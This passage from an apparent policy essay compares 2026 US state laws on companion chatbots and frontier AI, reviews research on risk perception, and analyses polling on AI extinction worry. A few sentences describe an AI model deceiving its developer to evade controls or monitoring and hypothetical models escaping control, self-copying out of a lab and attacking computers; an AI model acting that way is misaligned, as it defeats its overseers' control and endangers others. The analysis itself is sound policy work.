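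By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol, and ten add protections for minors. Most of these protections apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, but Colorado and Georgia require companies to make reasonable attempts to estimate users' ages. Under an unusually strict rule in Connecticut, a company can't offer a companion chatbot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

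California's legislature had approved a similar test in AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to the California State Assembly's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the bill would have kept companion chatbots from children if they were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. The legislature had already narrowed the bill to the most serious harms in response to opponents.

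SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, regulates how companies design and run chatbots. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must determine each user's age or give everyone a child's protections. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess and document the risks to them, including severe psychological harm, and take measures that reasonably reduce those risks. By default, children's accounts are limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, with push notifications and long-term memory off, and only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of chatbot behavior, such as simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and discouraging a child from taking breaks.

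Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, but does not delay that deletion. California statutes normally take effect on January 1, so on a plain reading the three-hour reminders will end six months before their replacement begins.

SB 1119 also requires an independent audit by 2029 and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, would have required annual audits.

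New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, has no audits or risk assessments. It prohibits twelve features outright, as the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) shows. It covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, including general-purpose ones, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Unless a company has used an approved method to establish that a user is an adult, it can't provide these features to that user. Some are obvious, such as promoting suicide or producing sexually explicit material. Others are common in ordinary conversation:

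- presenting something as the chatbot's personal opinion
- flattering the user
- using information about the user's health that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum thinks several of the categories are too vague. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as Levy reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The list also defines unlawful features largely by the content of the chatbot's output, so a court could object to it much as Judge Mendez objected to AB 2839. Courts have not settled whether that output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it is, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death.

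The attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. An earlier version also let private individuals sue for punitive damages, according to a Business Council of New York State memo opposing the bill, but the final law has no such provision. Bills on visible harms also lose some of their strongest provisions before they become law, so the loss of such provisions from a catastrophic-risk bill doesn't by itself show that legislators take catastrophic risk less seriously.

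### Frontier models, version by version

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further than any frontier law now in force. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The bill would also have required the developer to assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

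All five versions below apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but they differ on nearly everything else.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial threshold for the main duties | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
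| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | $500 million | Over $1 billion | $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
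| Penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and publish a report on each new model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The law protects whistleblowers as well. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not ban the release of dangerous models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan had all moved away from SB 1047's most disputed provisions, including liability for developers.

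The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists ten topics that the state's version of the framework must cover. They include the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside evaluators and the risks from a company's internal use of a model. The company itself decides how much danger is too much, so it can comply with the law by setting lenient thresholds and following a weak plan.

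The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It wanted companies to have a legal duty to keep reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, and it wanted agencies to be able to set standards. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53 each year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Still, one can reasonably argue that when nobody yet knows what a good standard would contain, publication at least lets outsiders compare companies' plans. A company can also now face a penalty for breaking its own framework, whereas before these laws it could drop a voluntary safety promise with little legal risk.

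New York came closest to keeping a substantive limit on release. The RAISE Act as passed prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. The ban was still in the act when it became law on December 19, 2025, according to the summary in AGORA. The March 2026 amendment removed the ban, along with a rule that covered some smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

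The amendment strengthened the act in other respects. It lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe. It also removed the requirements that a harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that those activities be a "substantial factor" in it (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). New York will have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, and large developers must register with that office and pay for it. They must also normally send it, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

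The duty to report incidents is narrow. Under New York's definition, the theft of a model or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only kind of incident that counts before any harm occurs is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer. The developer would probably not have to report this as an incident, even though it would be a useful warning.

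Illinois requires yearly independent audits, which California had dropped twice. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, whereas New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. All three states let companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois requires that standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own.

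Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection and doesn't require frontier developers to publish a framework or report incidents. The law protects employees from retaliation for reporting a danger, even if the company has broken no safety rule.

California took up AI auditing again in September 2026 but did not add an audit requirement to SB 53. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. California had no independent audit requirement for AI when a state Assembly committee analyzed SB 813. SB 1119 seems to have created the first, for children's chatbots.

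### How much a violation can cost

New York's act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue and a smaller share for a larger company. Courts are to consider how severe the violation was, but the cap stays the same however many people it endangered.

The maximum penalty under SB 1119 rises with the number of children affected. A negligent violation can cost a company up to $1 million if it affects 200 children and up to $500 million if it affects 100,000. A court could award far less, but the potential penalty is large enough to influence how a company designs its product.

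SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as in the original RAISE Act. For a $1 billion model, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. These percentages would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

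The California chatbot laws, SB 243 and SB 1119, also let victims sue, while the New York and Illinois frontier laws create no private right to sue. New York's act preserves remedies under other laws, so survivors of a disaster could still bring a negligence claim, and evidence that a developer had ignored its own framework might help them. But they would have to prove that the model caused their injuries, and the developer might not have enough money to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

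This makes early enforcement more important for catastrophic risk than for most visible harms, and the frontier laws do allow earlier enforcement. New York's attorney general will be able to sue a large developer before anyone is hurt if it fails to publish a framework or breaks it, whereas a prosecutor can't bring charges under a deepfake law until somebody has made or shared a deepfake.

### Have catastrophic-risk laws stalled?

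Frontier AI legislation stalled after the veto of SB 1047 but has since advanced. California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws in less than a year, and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced related bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard.

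The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* treats the laws as a coordinated set, with transparency from California, an oversight office from New York and audits from Illinois, and compares the result to the European Union's AI Act. That seems too generous, because none of the three laws lets officials keep a model off the market if they judge it too dangerous, and Illinois's audits don't start until 2028.

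"Few, later and weaker" is a more accurate description of catastrophic-risk laws, although "later" isn't always true. States were passing deepfake laws by 2019, six years before the first frontier AI law. But in California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, two weeks before SB 243, which covers companion chatbots.

The frontier laws are clearly weaker than SB 1047. They are also weaker than the 2026 chatbot laws, which limit what a product can do and set penalties that grow with the number of violations or victims. But they require more of companies in advance than a typical deepfake law does, and Illinois's audits will be twice as frequent as California's audits of chatbots. The fairest summary is probably that the frontier laws are few and weaker than first proposed.

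The contrast is sharpest in Connecticut, where a company can't offer a companion chatbot to a child if it can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harms. The state has no comparable rule for a frontier model that could foreseeably help someone build a biological weapon.

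## How do people judge vivid risks and risks without precedent?

Psychology offers a ready explanation for contrasts like Connecticut's, but the availability heuristic and probability neglect predict opposite reactions to a catastrophe that has never happened. Anyone who explains laws by salience therefore has to specify when each tendency is stronger.

### Availability

In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) tested the availability heuristic in experiments with 877 participants. In one, participants heard a list of names, for example 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and judged whether it contained more women or more men. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Those names were easier to recall, and people seem to have taken that as a sign that there were more of them.

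The heuristic usually works because, as Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged, common things tend to come to mind more easily. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues in which participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. A likely reason is that people hear and talk more about murders.

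People give recent events more weight than old ones when they judge risks. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) cites research showing that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. He expects governments to make the same mistake, with too much control of small risks that people remember and too little of large ones that they don't.

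### How a worry spreads

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a judgment about a risk can spread until much of a country shares it. In an *availability cascade*, people who know little about a risk adopt the views of others who seem worried, while people with doubts keep quiet to protect their reputations. Each public expression of worry makes the risk easier for others to bring to mind, so concern can grow without new evidence. A striking event usually starts the process, and activists, companies or politicians may help it spread.

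Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste in an old canal. The local government later developed the area, with a school on the canal site and more than 200 houses nearby. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. In 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs started organizing her neighbors. That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

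The second wave came in 1980, after a study found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked the study to the press before other scientists had reviewed it, and in May it reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The same month, residents held two Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials hostage, and President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

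According to Kuran and Sunstein, nobody ever proved that Love Canal was a significant danger to anyone. The EPA took 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and reported in 1982 that it had found no evidence of contamination. But preliminary findings from a later state study of about 6,000 former residents showed high rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancer, the Sun Journal reported, although the numbers were small enough to be misleading. The study's final results came out in 2009 and, according to Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, showed no unusual rate of early death, cancer or birth defects. The panic probably exceeded the danger, but people living beside a chemical dump had good reason to worry.

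The EPA had been drafting a law on abandoned waste before the publicity began, so the cascade supplied political support for Superfund rather than the idea for it. That is a more modest role than the phrase "mass scare" suggests.

Social pressure is strongest when children are at risk. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA's estimate was one in 111,000, which it later lowered to one in 250,000. By the time the agency announced its first figure, many schools had stopped serving apples, and the manufacturer soon took Alar off the American market. Some scientists still defend the original warning. But as Kuran and Sunstein observe, no official wants a reputation for being lax about children's health, so politicians who doubt such a warning keep quiet, and the public hears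 mostly from people who are worried.

They chose their historical cases because the cases fit the theory, so the evidence shows that cascades can happen, but not how often they do or how often the worry turns out to be wrong. They also count the civil rights movement as a cascade, so calling something a cascade doesn't mean it was a mistake.

### Probability neglect

An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) supports the opposite prediction, that people will do too much about an unlikely catastrophe. Participants imagined an experiment in which they might lose $20 or might receive a painful but harmless electric shock, and stated how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, give the median answers:

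| Bad outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

Avoiding a bad outcome that is 99 times as likely should be worth roughly 99 times as much. Most of the error is in how people value avoiding the 1% chance. A 99% chance of losing $20 is an expected loss of $19.80, so paying $18 to avoid it is about right, while a 1% chance is an expected loss of only 20 cents. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of it should be worth about 10 cents, but the typical participant offered $7, which is 70 times as much.

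Different people answered each version, so nobody compared a 1% chance with a 99% chance directly, and a single probability is hard to turn into a price. The people who might lose $20 faced the same difficulty but responded far more to the odds, so the emotion seems to have made a difference.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, tried a more realistic case, the removal of arsenic from drinking water. They asked law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a risk of cancer. Some students read only that the risk was cancer. Others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and would eat away at the internal organs. These are the average answers at Harvard, with medians in brackets:

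| Risk eliminated | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |

Students would pay about four times as much on average to eliminate a risk ten times as large when the description was plain, but only about 1.2 times as much when it was gruesome. With the gruesome description, the median was higher for the smaller risk. An earlier round at the University of Chicago produced the same medians. The samples were tiny, with as few as 13 students in a group, and the reversal in the medians is far from statistically significant, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

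Anger can have a similar effect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a study from the 1990s that compared nuclear waste, which somebody imposes on a community, with radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People found nuclear waste much more threatening even when the risk and consequences were identical. Outrage affected how threatened they felt almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. If this carries over to AI, people should react more strongly to a danger they can blame on a company than to one that seems to be nobody's fault.

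Sunstein expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see a precaution's drawbacks. He cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing to accept expense and delay for a small reduction in the risk of a crash. He also allows that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign a probability.

### The identifiable victim

Many discussions of vivid harms also rely on the *identifiable-victim effect*, the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to statistical victims. The best-known evidence comes from field experiments on charitable giving in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). People gave more than twice as much after reading about one hungry girl as after reading about hunger among millions. People who were taught about this inconsistency gave less to the girl but no more to the millions.

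The effect has not replicated well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 2007 work, by Maier and colleagues in 2024. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and the confidence interval ruled out anything above 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans online and found no support for the effect. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found a small effect in earlier studies. Large preregistered replications are stronger evidence than a collection of older studies, so the effect is probably small and may not exist outside particular settings.

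Even when a harm is vivid, its vividness may not be why people care more about it. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports that earlier tests only weakly supported that explanation. They strongly supported another, that people care more when a harm falls on a large share of a group. A disease that kills all 100 people in a group seems worse than one that kills 100 people across a country, and a single named victim is, in effect, a group of one. By that logic, human extinction should alarm people a great deal because it would kill everyone in the group, although this is an inference that the tests did not measure.

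An explanation of deepfake laws should therefore not depend on extra sympathy for a named victim. She may matter for more ordinary reasons, such as being able to call her legislator or file a lawsuit.

### Risks that nobody has experienced

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the mismanagement of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, but they can see the catch shrink and agree on limits. A rare catastrophe may give no such warning, as Wiener wrote in a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*. It happens suddenly, with little or no chance to respond.

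Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, attributes the neglect of unprecedented risks to psychology and politics. The first cause is the *unavailability heuristic*, the tendency to treat something as unlikely when no example comes to mind. Uneventful experience can make this worse. In an experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, participants learned about gambles by choosing repeatedly and seeing the results. They chose a gamble with a rare but large loss 79% of the time, as though the loss hardly mattered. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, even a warning can lose its effect once people have taken a risk many times without harm. Each release of a more capable AI model that causes no disaster could weaken warnings about AI in the same way.

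*Mass numbing* affects how people respond to the size of a harm rather than its likelihood. Their concern does not rise in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths do not feel a thousand times as bad as a million. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) links this to a lack of emotional memory, since people judge risks partly by how past events felt and nobody remembers the end of a civilization. The evidence for numbing is probably weaker than the evidence for availability, because some of it comes from donation experiments similar to ones that failed to replicate.

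Wiener's remaining cause, *underdeterrence*, would operate even if everyone judged risks perfectly. The threat of punishment restrains people only if they will be able to pay and somebody will be left to punish them. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* points out that nobody can sue an AI developer after human extinction. Politicians also have little reason to consider exotic risks, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), because they are very unlikely to face scrutiny later for having ignored them.

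If Wiener is right, experts should worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, even though the public usually worries more about familiar, salient hazards. He also thinks the best argument for precaution is that societies can't learn from such a catastrophe by experiencing it. But he doesn't think every imaginable disaster deserves action. The 2005 review points out that the number of conceivable catastrophes grows without limit as one considers smaller probabilities, and that measures against one may cause another.

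### When does neglect turn into overreaction?

Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that availability can push people toward action or inaction. With probability neglect included, the theory could explain almost any law after the fact, so it is useful only if someone can predict which tendency will dominate.

How people respond to a risk most plausibly depends first on whether it has their attention. They are likely to neglect it while they have no concrete picture of the event and no reason to think about it. Once they have a picture that frightens or angers them, they are likely to respond with little regard for how probable the event is (probability neglect), particularly if the drawbacks of acting are hard to see. Research on insurance fits this pattern. People tend to buy too little insurance against catastrophes, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes an argument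 that worry lowers the threshold at which they notice very small risks, and so leads them to buy more. A review, *High impact low probability events*, likewise finds that people prepare too little before a disaster and overreact after it.

This also explains how both sets of experiments can be right. Rottenstreich and Hsee told participants about the shock and asked what they would pay to avoid it. Their results show how people treat a risk they are already thinking about, but not whether they would have thought of it unprompted.

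Fiction may also supply the vivid images that people use to judge risks. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear catastrophe, opened in 1979, earlier in the same month as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The accident released so little radiation that a presidential commission expected it to cause less than one case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the film reinforced the accident's effect on public opinion. Orders for reactors had already collapsed for economic reasons, so they overstate that effect when they blame it for a 30-year halt in the construction of new plants. Because a real accident also happened, the case can't show how a film would affect opinion by itself.

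Sunstein's *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007) asked why the United States had responded aggressively to one potentially catastrophic risk, terrorism, and done little about another, climate change. The country had spent more on the Iraq war than it could have expected to spend on complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. After September 11, 2001, every American could picture a terrorist attack, but climate change had no comparable event. Terrorism also had culprits to be angry at and present-day victims. Sunstein predicted that Americans would support substantial action on climate change only if the cost turned out to be low or something, perhaps a salient incident, convinced them that they had much to gain fairly soon.

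The comparison fits the attention-first account, because people showed probability neglect for the risk they could picture. But it is a weak test because terrorism and climate change differ in vividness, blame, timing and cost, and each difference predicts the same result. An American who cared only about near-term benefits to Americans might also have preferred spending on terrorism, without making any error about probability.

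It is also difficult to show that Americans overreacted to terrorism. Some private choices do look like mistakes. Many people drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks, and ideas42's *The Availability Heuristic* cites an estimate that the extra driving killed 1,600 of them. The low number of deaths from terrorism since then is weaker evidence of overreaction. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that deaths may be low because terrorism gets so much attention. Similarly, a lack of AI catastrophes would not prove that precautions against them had been unnecessary, because the precautions might have prevented them.

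### A deepfake of a classmate and a loss of control

None of these experiments involved deepfakes or advanced AI. This table's second column describes the evidence for each mechanism, and the last two columns are inference.

| Mechanism | Evidence | Deepfake of a classmate | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Experiments | Parents who know of a case think that such cases are common | People who can't recall a case think that it won't happen |
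| Availability cascade | Selected histories | One school's case prompts parents elsewhere to speak up, and legislators fear seeming indifferent to children | Nothing starts a cascade until an incident or a convincing story gives people a picture |
| Probability neglect | Experiments, some very small | Parents want protection however unlikely their own child is to be a victim | People who picture the outcome want strong action whether its probability is 1% or 0.01% |
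| Identifiable victim | Early experiments and two failed replications | Perhaps a little extra sympathy | None, because there is no victim to name |
| Underdeterrence | Argument, not experiment | Little, because courts can punish offenders | Developers may be unable to pay, or nobody may be left to sue them |

Applying these experiments to deepfakes requires fairly little extrapolation. The harm is real, the victims are often children, and the culprit may be a boy in the same class, which gives people somebody to blame. The experiments can't show whether parents overestimate how common deepfakes are. Events that come to mind easily are usually more common, so parents who think deepfakes are spreading may be correct.

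It is harder to predict how people will react to the risk of losing control of AI. The phrase "loss of control" is abstract and may not bring any image to mind. A concrete story, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory and disabling a hospital's computers, might provoke dread, or it might seem like science fiction and leave people unmoved. The experiments don't show which reaction is more likely, because they used shocks and cancer, which everyone already believes are real.

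If people did demand action on loss of control regardless of its probability, they would not necessarily be wrong. Experts disagree widely about the odds, which brings the case close to Sunstein's exception for risks without a known probability. *From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty* suggests that some apparent biases, such as a strong aversion to losses, may be sound when small risks accumulate and nobody would recover from the worst outcome.

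The account predicts that concern about deepfakes will grow as cases accumulate. It also predicts that concern about loss of control will stay low for years, then jump after the first incident that people can picture, even if it does little damage and experts learn nothing new from it. Opinion polls can't easily test this, because asking people about an AI catastrophe brings it to mind.

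## What do voters fear from AI, and how much does it affect their vote?

In late September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll two weeks later, 35% said AI was among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% who said the same of the economy (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

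The same person could easily give all three answers, because they measure different things. Worry is how bad or likely someone thinks a harm is. Policy support is whether they favor a rule when a pollster describes it. *Issue importance* is how highly a voter ranks an issue against others, so it is the only one of the three that compares AI with rent and health care. The pollster's prompt also affects it less.

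### Worry

Three polls in 2026 asked about human survival or extinction, and their results range from 27% to 73%.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
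| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be very concerned that it could happen, but should not call it likely. The Politico poll, described in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), falls in between, with 63% seeing at least a moderate risk. Timing may matter too, because both September polls followed public warnings from the heads of AI companies, while The Argument, an online magazine, conducted its poll three months before those polls.

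Concern was lower when a poll question didn't mention AI. In March 2026, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. Some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI risks very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). The gap was narrower in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

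### Support for rules

Quinnipiac's September poll also found 86% in favor of making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. This question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, but slower development is a vague drawback that many people would welcome. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

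Support for a complete halt depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want slower development, not an end to it. Many of the 48% who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably accept a less restrictive policy, which weakens that figure as evidence of a mandate for a pause.

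People are also less sure about concrete legislative questions than about regulation in general. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, 48% said AI should be "much more regulated" and 27% said "somewhat more regulated". When asked about the federal government blocking state AI laws, 31% supported the idea, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure.

Rules on a visible harm are about as popular as safety standards. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults how the federal government should handle AI-generated images or audio in political ads. Thirty-eight percent wanted a ban and 45% wanted mandatory disclosure, so 83% favored some rule. The two questions differ too much for the three-point gap with safety standards to be meaningful. If legislatures simply followed policy support, they would have little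 reason to pass dozens of deepfake laws but only three frontier laws.

### Importance to the vote

The economy led every pre-election poll, usually by a wide margin. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,062 adults, 3,917 of them registered voters, between September 28 and October 4 (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Of the registered voters, 84% considered the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In Gallup's October survey, the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Voters of both parties also wanted the next Congress to concentrate on affordability and ending the war (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress*).

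In AP-NORC's poll of 1,119 adults on October 8–12, 35% chose AI, but respondents could name many issues. The percentages for the economy, the cost of living (84%), health care (69%), the Iran war (64%) and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three of these five. In The Argument's June poll, which allowed only two issues, 6% chose AI. The autumn's news about AI may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the two-issue limit.

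Congressional staff seem to have expected AI to be a low priority for voters. In an April survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior staffers thought AI and data centers would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

AI seems to matter more to voters when the issue is data-center construction. In a Gallup poll reported by EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters said this construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the Iran war. In Quinnipiac's March poll, opponents of a local data center chose from three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use, and 41% noise. So concern about the cost of living drives some of the votes that AI influences.

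### Do people who expect extinction rank AI higher?

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, gives the most useful evidence on how worry relates to importance, because The Argument put both questions to the same people. Twenty-seven percent thought extinction from AI likely, 6% named AI among their top two issues, and 25% did the first without the second. Subtraction gives the rest:

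| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not think so, or is unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7.4% of voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction ranked AI highly as an issue (2 in 27), compared with about 5.5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Believing that extinction is likely seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

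The comparison is fragile because it depends on the 2% in the first cell, which is the difference between two rounded numbers. If each published figure is correct to the nearest whole percent, that cell could be anything from 1% to 3%. At one extreme, 4% of the believers and 7% of the others ranked AI highly, making believers about half as likely to do so. At the other extreme, the figures are 11% and 3%, making believers about three times as likely. Jain describes the 25% as "exactly one-quarter". If that is literally true, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 2.2 times as likely, so believers could still have been either less or more likely than the others to rank AI highly.

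Sampling error is another reason for doubt. About 60 of the roughly 812 believers in the sample ranked AI highly, compared with about 120 of the 2,196 others. With groups of that size, a gap of 1.9 points falls just short of statistical significance, even if the percentages are exact.

However the figures were rounded, at least 89% of the people who thought extinction was likely did not include AI among their top two issues.

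But "don't care" is too strong a description of these voters. A voter might care a great deal about AI and still put health care and the cost of living first because she can't pay for her insulin. The extinction question, as Jain summarizes it, also doesn't give a date, and someone who expects extinction in 2090 may reasonably vote on this year's prices. Voters who do care about AI also need somebody to vote for. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought neither party would do a good job.

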